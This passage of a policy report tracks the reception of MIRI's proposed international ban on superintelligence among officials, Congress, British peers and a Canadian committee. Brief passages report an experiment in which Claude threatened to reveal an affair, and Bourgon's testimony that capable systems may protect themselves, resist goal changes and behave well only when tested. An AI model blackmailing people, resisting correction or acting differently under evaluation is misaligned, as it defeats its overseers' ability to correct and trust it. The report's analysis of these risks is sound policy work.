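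Serving White House officials who commented publicly were hostile. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, had recently dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and that David Sacks, its AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Both men were rejecting warnings about AI in general, not MIRI's treaty.

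### The American lead and export controls

Many security specialists judge a halt by its effect on competition with China, and think it would give away an advantage. David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, took this view before a Senate committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), he said that "America must win the AI race with China" and that computing power would probably decide it. He cited estimates that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and that Huawei would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He wanted Congress to protect that lead by tightening export controls on chips, chipmaking machinery and remote access to data centres.

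Feith argued for a rival policy but did not discuss MIRI or a treaty, so his testimony is not a rebuttal. Scher and colleagues concede his main point, listing the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, but they argue that winning the race would not help if the winner could not control what it built. Export controls slow China down but do not limit American companies, and by MIRI's reasoning an American superintelligence would be just as deadly.

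The two policies still overlap. The MIRI draft uses export controls against states that stay outside the agreement, and Feith supported the Chip Security Act, the location-checking bill that Beall had also backed. Either policy would require a government to know where AI chips are.

Feith's evidence suggests that the United States is far from knowing that. He cited an independent analysis estimating that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of about 660,000, or a third of China's computing power. One per cent of that median, about 6,600 chips, could reach the MIRI draft's prohibited training threshold in under two days if gathered in one place. A cluster that size falls between the larger ones that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find and the much smaller ones they expect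 to be quite difficult to find. Crossing the threshold would not by itself produce a superintelligence, since companies have already trained models beyond it. But the smuggling makes it harder to trust an initial declaration of how many chips China holds.

MIRI can reply that smugglers succeeded when China had no duty to report the chips and the United States had little right to look for them. Under the draft treaty, both governments would declare their clusters and accept inspections, while their intelligence services searched for any clusters the other had not declared. This is a reasonable answer for large data centres, if China agrees to these terms. Feith and MIRI have not debated the point directly.

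### Deterrence instead of a treaty

Early in 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed a different way to restrain both countries. He made the proposal with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. The sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities. Fear of losing a project this way would discourage states from starting one.

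MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis, tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. For example, a state must be able to see when its rival crosses a red line. It must also be able to carry out its threat, and the expected damage must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain.

Abecassis thought the red lines were the main weakness. Hendrycks had suggested acting when thousands of AI systems were doing AI research without human help, a stage he calls an intelligence recursion. Abecassis replied that this was about as late as anyone could react, and that such a process might move too fast to stop. Companies might also automate research so gradually that no single step would justify an attack. A foreign government would struggle to judge a model's abilities when the model's own developers could not predict them. If the government threatened sabotage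 to force inspections, it would first have to detect the violations that the inspections were supposed to reveal.

He also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a rival. If a training run were sabotaged, its developers could return to a saved version of the model. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If sabotage only delayed a rival that expected to dominate the world, the deterring state would have to threaten something worse, which would increase the danger of war.

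Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), that by most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They argued that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested that red line. They also argued that sabotage does not have to stop a project completely, because it can make a dangerous method more expensive, and a state that spends heavily on protecting its project against sabotage reveals its intentions.

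The reply is persuasive about precision, but it does not really solve the problem of gradual automation. Unlike a large attack on a power grid, a company's AI systems taking over another few per cent of its research is not obvious when it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that regular talks between governments would clarify which steps were unacceptable.

By then the two sides had come closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Abecassis wanted deterrence to begin earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, where outsiders can see more. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that inspections could help states commit to earlier red lines. The two sides still differ on what must come first. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not build a verification system without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage is one. MIRI wants governments to agree on the limits first and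 keep sabotage as a last resort. Scher and colleagues do not include deterrence among the objections they answer in the November draft, so this part of the argument has changed little since September 2025.

### Checking compliance

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they had a robust way to detect and stop violations. MIRI agrees. Scher compares the problem to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals and checked each other's compliance. If the other side said it had closed a data centre, he would want to confirm it and would not "just want to take them at their word".

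The treaty has an advantage over MAIM here because an inspector can count chips and measure electricity, while a spy has to judge from a distance whether a model can automate research. Research is harder to watch than chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, informants and intelligence work.

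Scher and colleagues do not promise that the agreement would succeed. The likely threats they name include secret projects backed by governments that have signed it. Leaders who suspected such a project might have to choose between tolerating the risk and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. The draft also lets countries keep their chips under supervision, so a government that openly broke the agreement could start training quickly. If the parties destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version so that people could keep using existing AI, and they admit they may have struck the wrong balance.

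Both sides agree that a halt needs verification, and neither claims that the methods are ready, though Hendrycks and Khoja call the early work promising. The concern that China would cheat is a serious practical objection to the treaty, and it applies equally to any other agreed limit on superintelligence, including one reached through deterrence.

### The risk of war

Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues objected that threats to sabotage AI projects are "unilateral and coercive". They also feared that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report these criticisms, answer that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and the race to superintelligence creates the danger of war whether or not anyone adopts their proposal.

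Rehman and his colleagues were criticising MAIM, but their objection also applies to Article XII of the MIRI draft, which allows one party to strike without the council's prior consent. Yudkowsky had made the threat explicit in 2023, when he wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In its May 2026 summary, MIRI gives much the same defence as Hendrycks and Khoja. It argues that states that understand the danger may attack anyway, so the agreement "seeks to avert military conflict" by giving them alternatives. Parties have five days to answer an inquiry about a suspected violation, and they can request inspections and impose sanctions before anyone uses force. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive coalition like those that former enemies have formed against a shared threat.

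The defence is strongest when the suspected violator is a small country outside the agreement. If the United States and China both wanted to stop it, that country would have little hope of winning a war and good reason to give up its project first. The defence is much weaker if the suspected violator is the United States or China. The precedents MIRI cites for military action include strikes on Iran, which, unlike either of them, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The council would review any attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself.

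Abecassis's essay on MAIM raises another difficulty for Article XII. In the war games he had seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt development. A treaty might make sabotage more effective, because a violator cut off from the chip supply could not easily replace what it lost. But China and the United States would begin with large stocks of chips and could retaliate, so a strike on either might start a war without stopping the project.

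## MIRI's meetings with members of Congress and the Sherman bill

While former officials debated the treaty, MIRI was privately making its case to serving politicians. By the end of 2025 it had reported that members of Congress had told it the book influenced them, though it did not name any. The best-documented case is Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, who introduced a bill in 2026 that his office says he developed in consultation with Soares. The bill would fund research into controlling AI but, as his office describes it, contains none of the four parts of MIRI's demand.

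### The private briefings

MIRI had no separate lobbying staff for this work. Bourgon, Soares and the researchers of the Technical Governance Team held most of the meetings with policymakers and national-security professionals. In its year-end appeal to donors, MIRI said that a larger team could do "much, much more" and that it wanted to hire additional spokespeople. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in total in 2025. Most of its policy work concerned the US federal government, but its governance researchers had also joined the working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI, where they tried to make the rules more relevant to misalignment.

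MIRI reported in the appeal that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI also found its conversations with policymakers "meaningfully more productive" than a year earlier, but said it did not yet know how much of this would lead to action.

MIRI referred to "various" members but did not say who they were, how many it had met, or what it had asked them to do. Some may have come to support a halt, or they may only have begun to take superintelligence seriously, which is a much smaller change. The claim also appeared in a fundraising appeal, and the members may only have been polite. It is still believable, because members who privately fear extinction have good reason not to say so publicly, and MIRI claimed only that the book had affected their thinking, not their votes.

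In the discussion below the appeal, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. An employee replied that MIRI wanted to stay flexible and try unusual projects without exhaustively justifying each one. When asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded, the employee said the book felt like a "slam dunk" but gave no measure of its effect on policymakers.

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), a survey by a user of the online forum LessWrong, gives a rough idea of how many members of Congress were likely to be receptive. The user had one AI model look up every member's public statements on AI and a second score them. About 20 members, roughly 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously in public, and a third of those were mainly concerned with beating China. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members. The user warned that the scores were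 noisy, and a commenter who works in policy pointed out that politicians' public statements can differ from their beliefs and votes.

Some of the 20 had been thinking about AI for decades. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, first programmed neural networks at a physics laboratory in the 1990s. If the members who praised the book came mostly from this group, the book may have sharpened opinions they already held. Winning over members who had never spoken about AI would be a greater achievement, but MIRI has published no evidence that the book did this.

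In late 2025, a member of Congress convinced by a MIRI briefing probably had no bill to introduce. MIRI had a draft treaty, but only a president can negotiate one. MIRI told donors that its governance team was only beginning to move from general questions, such as what an international halt would look like, to specific ones, such as which laws Congress should pass first if it wanted to monitor chips. It hoped to produce "shovel-ready packages" to hand directly to politicians.

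### The United Nations and The Hill

Around the time of the appeal, the Scientific Advisory Board of the UN Secretary-General invited Aaron Scher to speak on an expert panel about AI verification. At about the same time, Bourgon testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. MIRI mentioned Scher's appearance in half a sentence and did not describe his recommendations. The invitation brought MIRI's work to people who advise the Secretary-General, but the board does not decide what the UN supports. Verification is the part of MIRI's demand most likely to interest people who oppose a halt, because any international limit on AI would need it.

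MIRI made its full demand in the spring of 2026 in an op-ed for The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress. According to the MIRI newsletter that announced AI StopWatch, the op-ed called on the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt on frontier AI development. The draft agreement gives the United States and China equal places on the council, so an appeal for American leadership probably suited this audience better than the draft's terms would have. The newsletter did not report that any member of Congress had taken up the proposal.

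### Sherman's long-standing concern

Sherman was worried about intelligent machines long before MIRI turned to politics. In 2005 he told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) that engineers were "roughly three decades away" from a self-aware computer far more intelligent than people. In a 2007 speech he said that engineered intelligence, whether from computer scientists or biologists, was a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. He predicted that intelligent computers would help people build still more intelligent ones, an idea also important to MIRI's argument. In 2008 he held hearings on how governments might control such technologies.

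By mid-January 2026, Sherman had held up the book at a congressional hearing and recommended it. He complained that AI companies were not really focused on the issue it raised, and said the title told the whole story. This prompted the LessWrong survey of Congress. It was a success for MIRI, since a legislator had used the book to make MIRI's argument in Congress. But Sherman had been making a similar argument for twenty years. Several other organisations concerned with extinction from AI have reportedly been in contact with his office, so Soares was probably not his only adviser.

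Sherman also describes the danger differently from MIRI. In a June 2026 speech at UCLA, which Brad Sherman's office (2026) published in *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later*, he said the book's authors believe that a self-aware, self-directed AI would find humanity "annoying and threatening" and quickly dispose of it. MIRI's argument doesn't require the AI to be annoyed or self-aware, since people might die as a side effect of its pursuit of some unrelated goal.

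He added that today's most powerful computers "don't seem to care if you unplug them". That claim is hard to reconcile with the blackmail experiment that Neal Dunn raised a year earlier.

### The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act

Sherman told the graduates that he had recently introduced "the most important legislation that I'll ever introduce". Brad Sherman's office, in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, explains that the bill is not about AI as a tool in human hands. It addresses the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives. The bill would authorise federal research grants and set up an AI Research and Threat Assessment Program at NIST, the standards agency. The programme would develop methods of monitoring AI systems for five things, and of preventing them:

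- self-awareness
- ambition
- self-preservation
- self-replication
- setting their own goals and objectives in any other way.

In his speech Sherman described this as putting a "small box" on top of a "big box". The big box is the AI, and the small box watches it and intervenes. He argues that the government must pay for the research because companies have little financial interest in it. His office says that the companies' safety research deals mostly with moderate, short-term harms such as loss of privacy, and that "virtually nothing" addresses catastrophic risks. This is an exaggeration. Anthropic and other developers study deception and loss of control, though they spend far less on it than on making their models more capable.

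Sherman's office says the United States spends trillions of dollars on defence against China and Russia and should start spending a "few million" on defence against AI. A few million dollars a year would be about the size of MIRI's own budget. Authorising grants would not provide the money, because Congress has to appropriate it separately.

None of the measures in the office's description would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. The description does not use that word, and it does not mention limits on training runs, tracking of chips or agreements with other countries. NIST develops measurements and standards and does not license AI models, so a company could keep training larger systems while the agency's researchers worked on ways to monitor them.

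Sherman accepts much of MIRI's warning but considers its remedy politically unrealistic, so his bill leaves out a pause. His office uses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to sum up the risk. It also says that the six-month pause Elon Musk and others called for in 2023 "didn't happen, nor is any future pause likely". Sherman gave his reason at UCLA, where he predicted that people would say China would build the technology if America did not.

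By MIRI's reasoning, the bill would not be enough even if the research went well, because a monitor that works on today's models might fail on a superintelligence that hid its abilities. The research could still be useful during a halt, when people would need to do the alignment work that might allow the halt to end. Without a halt, the monitor would have to keep up with models that grow every few months.

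It is not known how much of the bill is Soares's work. "In consultation with" could describe one conversation or months of drafting, and Sherman's office does not say which provisions Soares suggested or whether he asked for a ban. MIRI had already supported partial measures in government consultations, and Soares may have thought a research bill was better than nothing. MIRI does not seem to have treated the bill as a major achievement. Its mid-2026 newsletter announced the op-ed, briefly mentioned a march in San Francisco, and included a longer item on Bernie Sanders's April forum, but did not mention the bill.

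The Sherman bill is at the third step on the scale of political responses, and the evidence linking it to MIRI has the highest grade, "MIRI named or consulted". Sherman had introduced the bill by 14 June 2026. His office's page lists no cosponsors or committee action.

### Sherman's amendments and his remark about a treaty

Four days after the speech, Sherman tried to add some of the same ideas to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) proposed a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that the government should work with frontier AI companies on research to control the same five traits. The amendment was shorter than his own bill and was also a concession, because the bill rests on the view that these companies have little interest in such research.

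Sherman's second *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would widen a definition in the defence bill to cover AI that might cause a widespread loss of human control. The definition would also cover signs of self-awareness, deception in pursuit of "uncontrollable goals", recursive self-improvement, attempts to avoid being shut down, and self-preservation as an "instrumental strategy", meaning that a system protects itself because it cannot achieve its goal if someone switches it off. The change would not prohibit anything by itself. Its language is much closer to MIRI's reasoning than Sherman's talk of annoyed machines, but AI safety researchers commonly use these terms, and Sherman could have got them from any of the groups in touch with his office.

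The House Rules Committee, which controls what the House may vote on, had numbered more than 1,300 submitted amendments and proposed to allow debate only on those on its own list.

Sherman came closer to MIRI's treaty in the UCLA speech than in any of these texts. He said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 "might well be a model" for controlling artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. Under that treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while five recognised nuclear powers may keep theirs. The MIRI draft borrows the inspections but would forbid everyone, including the United States and China, to build superintelligence. Sherman did not say which countries, if any, he would allow to build it. He asked the graduates to think less about beating China and more about how to "work with all nations" so that intelligence remains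 "a human monopoly". His statement about an international agreement counts as a remark, the first step on the scale, because his bill dealt only with research.

### The April 2026 roundtable

Two months before that speech, on 16 April, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and companies that use the technology. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report republished by Dave Min's office, describes worries including chatbots handling sensitive government data, pornographic images of real people, the use of AI in the war with Iran, and AI's energy use. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model might make its own moral judgement and refuse to let American forces take lethal action.

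Mythos, an Anthropic model, also alarmed many members. The company had released it only to selected customers because it appeared able to break into major institutions. MIRI saw an opportunity in this news, and in a Fox News segment that spring Bourgon connected Mythos to MIRI's broader concerns about advanced AI. At the roundtable, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

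Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but he still wanted the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research" because people need to know much more about how the models work. Sherman's bill would do roughly that, so someone who rejects MIRI's prediction entirely could support it. This makes the bill easier to pass but weaker evidence that Congress is moving towards MIRI's view.

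Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, did not trust Congress to pass sensible rules in time and imagined finding ten years later that "the house is on fire." Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if legislators did not prepare for AI's effects on their districts. The account republished by Min's office names no speaker from MIRI and reports no proposal for an international agreement, even in response to Crane's question. Mark Beall was on the panel. He had told another House committee in writing ten months earlier that a treaty might be necessary, but the account reports only his warning that the United States could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress did not act on national security.

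## Parliamentarians in Britain and Canada, 2025 to summer 2026

Eleven weeks before the Washington roundtable, the British House of Lords debated whether the government should propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. The peer who secured the debate began by thanking ControlAI, a campaign group separate from MIRI that briefs legislators and asks for their public support. ControlAI says its work led to parliamentary hearings in Canada, where MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, testified in November 2025.

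### How ControlAI briefs legislators

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that she first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI. This was slow, so she also wrote to people with no known interest and kept following up until they replied. Those who agreed to meet had a 45-minute briefing. Most knew little about AI beyond using chatbots for small jobs such as drafting a speech, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so few offices had time to study the subject.

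She advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the listener will expect a campaigner to prove it. She starts with the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and company heads said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and lets the politician read the signatories' names. Then she explains their concerns. One is that developers grow AI systems rather than build them. She cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed that people understand perhaps 3% of how the systems work. She also carries press cuttings and a YouGov poll, made with ControlAI, in which 87% of British respondents wanted developers to prove their systems were safe before releasing them.

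At the end of the meeting, ControlAI asks the politician to sign a public statement. García Martínez considers this the real test of whether the meeting was worthwhile, since parliamentarians are too polite to say if it wasted their time. By May 2025 one in three had signed. Public signatures are better evidence than the private praise MIRI reported from unnamed members of Congress, because anyone can look up who signed and ask them about it.

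ControlAI's Andrea (2026) published totals up to January 2026 and updated some in March. lgonza (2026) and a co-author then gave a British figure for May.

| Date | ControlAI's count |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 British parliamentarians briefed |
| January 2026 | Over 200 parliamentarians briefed across all countries; more than 110 British supporters |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed |
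| 5 May 2026 | 125 British supporters |

All these counts, including the May figure, come from ControlAI, and lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. Outsiders can check the signatures against a published list, but they cannot check the briefings. Most of the American briefings were with congressional staff, since by May ControlAI had briefed only 18 members of Congress.

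Of the 125 British supporters, 93 sat at Westminster. About 46 of these were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, and the rest were members of the Lords. The other 32 supporters belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which do not decide British foreign policy. By then almost half of the politicians ControlAI met were signing, up from a third a year earlier. About three people did this work full time.

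### What the British supporters signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain repeats the 2023 warning. It praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The signatories ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The statement does not mention a treaty or a ban, and it contains none of the four parts of MIRI's demand. Supporters do not have to predict extinction themselves, because the first paragraph only reports what scientists and executives have said. Labour itself made the promise of regulation at the 2024 election, so a Labour MP could sign without opposing party policy, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government. This probably helped ControlAI attract people as far apart as John McDonnell, on the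 left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne.

ControlAI wants much more than what its British supporters signed. According to its account of its US work, it tells American legislators that it wants a global prohibition on superintelligence, and that it does not support moratoriums on data centres because they do not address extinction. Andrea describes a coalition of countries that would pass national bans and then agree on international ones, with inspections and sanctions like those used to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This covers the ban, verification and some enforcement, but not the immediate halt to large training runs that MIRI proposes. ControlAI's plan also gives Britain and Canada a larger role than the MIRI draft, which gives control to the United States and China. ControlAI thinks medium-sized countries can help to start the coalition.

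### Lord Fairfax's debate on control of AI

The first Lords debate took place on 8 January 2026, in a committee room where peers discuss a question and hear a minister's answer without voting. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human oversight. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, he made three requests of the government:

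- to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction
- to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain
- to champion an international agreement prohibiting it.

Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare, and Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, a Labour peer, said she had learned from its briefings that no technical solution was in sight. Other speeches used material that García Martínez also uses. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park quoted Amodei's 3%, and Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, said that AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece. Nine of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister are on ControlAI's list of supporters, but the list is undated and some may have signed after they spoke.

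Their speeches show that signing did not always mean supporting a ban. Goldsmith wanted superintelligence prohibited until people know how to control it. He said the most advanced AI depends on scarce chipmaking machines and huge data centres, and asked whether governments should control access to the chips and require emergency shutdown mechanisms. These ideas resemble MIRI's plans for verification and an off switch. Baroness Kidron, who had also signed, was more worried about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister and another signatory, wanted an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence before any regulation.

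Lord Leong replied for the government. He said that the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, had tested more than 30 models, and that ministers would fund up to £15 million of research into keeping AI controllable. He also said that existing regulators, such as those for data protection, should regulate most AI at the point where people use it. When the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general AI "a free pass", Leong said the government was still consulting on at what level to regulate. He did not accept or reject any of Fairfax's three requests, but he promised to write to peers whose questions he had missed.

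### Lord Hunt's debate on a moratorium

Three weeks later, on 29 January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked directly whether ministers planned "proposals for an international moratorium on the development of superintelligent AI". Hansard (2026) records ten speakers before the minister, of whom five favoured a moratorium or prohibition and five thought it unworkable, premature or wrong. Four of the ten are on ControlAI's list, and all four were in favour.

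Hunt argued that no government, including Washington and Beijing, has an interest in losing control of its military systems or infrastructure. He said countries had reached agreements in worse times, citing a 1980s nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones also cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. He said every country had signed it within two years, but universal ratification took until 2009. The protocol is also an imperfect precedent because manufacturers could sell substitutes for the banned chemicals. A country that gave up superintelligence would still have ordinary AI, but the companies racing to build superintelligence clearly do not consider the two equivalent.

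Foster came closest to MIRI's demand. She wanted a moratorium "with verifiable commitments from all major AI-developing nations", which covers two of the demand's four parts, the ban and verification. Hunt also reported that Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company Google DeepMind, had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. That commits him to little unless somebody can get the others to agree.

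Lord Markham, a Conservative, doubted that anybody could enforce a moratorium. He said North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though they need large, visible facilities. He expected superintelligence to need fewer resources and be easier to hide, and feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it while the West held back. Part of his argument was against a "one-sided moratorium", but Hunt wanted an international one. The largest AI training runs need data centres that are hard to conceal, so al-Qaeda is not a plausible competitor at present. But if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, as MIRI expects, Markham's objection will become stronger. The MIRI draft restricts research partly for this reason, but none of the peers who supported a moratorium suggested doing that.

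Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, also thought a moratorium unenforceable, and said he had reached this view after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. He wanted the government to consult on regulating general AI, including whether the law should compel companies to open their models to safety testing. He preferred a separate commission to investigate the ethics of superintelligence, an idea proposed by Baroness Harding of Winscombe. She admired the inquiry Mary Warnock led in the 1980s, which recommended a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos at a time when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Hunt used the same example to argue that Britain could set rules before a technology arrives. Unlike the embryo rule, which Britain could decide for itself, a ban on superintelligence would need other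 countries to take part.

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but expected Donald Trump's administration to obstruct one. Her objection was stronger than Markham's because it did not depend on a technical forecast. MIRI's draft cannot take effect without the United States. Neville-Jones concluded that Britain should meanwhile require its researchers and companies to report what they were doing.

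Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, did not say whether the government had any plans for a moratorium. She listed Britain's international work, including its role in coordinating a network of ten members that share methods of testing AI, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. She said Britain's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took this as a dismissal of Hunt's call. This reading is reasonable, because a minister with plans for a moratorium would have mentioned them.

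The peers' speeches were remarks on the four-step scale, and the minister's reply was a government position. ControlAI had reached many more legislators than ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to late 2025, and about one with ControlAI. These meetings do not prove that the industry determined the policy.

On 3 February Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when the government expected superintelligence. Leong answered that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security, according to Hansard (2026). By July Berger was leading ControlAI's British campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 125 lawmakers supported it. A former defence secretary, writing for the defence think tank RUSI upon retiring from the Lords, called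 for a prohibition and compared the threat to nuclear war.

### A shutdown power, and MIRI's absence

In March 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one likely to cause widespread failure of critical infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. According to Andrea, the amendment defines superintelligent AI as AI that can endanger national security on its own, evade human control and destabilise relations between countries. This is broader than the definition in the MIRI draft, which covers only AI able to destroy humanity.

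Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It resembles the domestic half of the off switch that MIRI has proposed since January 2024, but it would give Britain no means of stopping development elsewhere. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May. In September Sobel had a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers urged the government to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

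There is no sign that MIRI's staff briefed any of these politicians. MIRI's account of its 2025 policy work mentions Washington, the European Union, Canada and the United Nations, but no meetings with British parliamentarians. Nobody in either Lords debate named MIRI, its staff or the book. By contrast, ControlAI says on its UK work page that it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office, and several peers confirmed that it helped them.

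MIRI may still have had an indirect influence. García Martínez quotes Yudkowsky in her advice to other campaigners, but the quotation is about explaining an unfamiliar subject, not superintelligence. The ideas in the debates were also available from many other sources. The British speeches and Sobel's amendment therefore count as "shared aim only", if they share an aim with MIRI at all.

### Bourgon's testimony in Ottawa

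Canadian legislators heard from MIRI directly on 26 November 2025, when Bourgon appeared before a parliamentary committee that had begun a study of AI. He told members that he had grown up in Ontario and that a race to superintelligence with anything like present methods would probably end in human extinction. The transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025) shows he asked Canada for fairly little. He wanted politicians to say openly that the race was too dangerous and to start a global conversation about stopping it, and he suggested that the House ask the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath.

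Bourgon assured members that Canadians could keep self-driving cars, AI for discovering drugs and "the chatbots of today". He said the only thing to stop was the race to AIs that surpass humans in every way, and that governments could stop it by controlling specialised chips and enormous data centres. His account was accurate about existing products but left out much of what MIRI wants. MIRI's draft agreement, published the same month, would prohibit even some new training runs smaller than the one behind DeepSeek-R1 and restrict much AI research. Bourgon's opening statement did not mention the agreement, and nobody asked him about its provisions for military strikes.

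Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked whether voluntary codes were enough or whether Canada needed a moratorium until it had robust regulations. Bourgon replied that one country slowing down would not prevent others from building a dangerous system, and that the best hope was to agree with international partners on "which frontiers we aren't going to push".

Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois, who had proposed the study, said he had read a MIRI document about an off switch and asked Bourgon to explain it. Bourgon said the name was misleading, because the switch would not shut down all AI. He described the model agreement as an attempt to work out what the switch would require, and conceded that the political will did not exist.

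Thériault also asked about the experiment in which Claude threatened to reveal an affair. Bourgon explained that, whatever its main goal, a capable system has reason to protect itself, gather resources and prevent people from changing its objective. He thought the examples so far looked clumsy and were not catastrophic. He worried that more capable systems would notice when people were testing them and behave well only then, so passing a test would prove less.

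Two other members, both Liberals, asked what to do next. Linda Lapointe asked where a global conversation should begin. Bourgon named the United Nations and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, but said he would defer to diplomats on which was best. This was a thin answer, given that his main request was for Canada to start this conversation. Leslie Church asked about making companies liable for harm. Bourgon thought liability useful but not enough to remove the incentives to race, and he suggested that governments should at least know who can train the most powerful systems.

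Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, compared fears about AI to earlier predictions that travelling by car at 100 kilometres an hour would kill people. Bourgon agreed that many past warnings about technology had been wrong but said that nuclear weapons had turned out to be real and that governments treat them differently from the internet. He added that a machine able to do scientific thinking could automate the work of automation.

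The other witness, Antoine Guilmain, a data protection lawyer, questioned the sense of "a moratorium on a type of technology we're unable to define". He preferred to adapt existing laws and give regulators more resources. He gave the example of a small-town gym that would face heavy paperwork under European rules if it wanted to use AI to give members feedback on their movements. MIRI's draft addresses the problem of definition by limiting the size of training runs, which inspectors can measure, and these limits would not affect the gym. Bourgon did not make these points at the hearing. When another member asked whether Parliament should use AI, he said yes and added that an AI model had helped him write his speech.

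The committee made no recommendation at the hearing, the first of its study. On this report's scales, Bourgon's appearance counts as testimony, and the link to MIRI has the highest grade.

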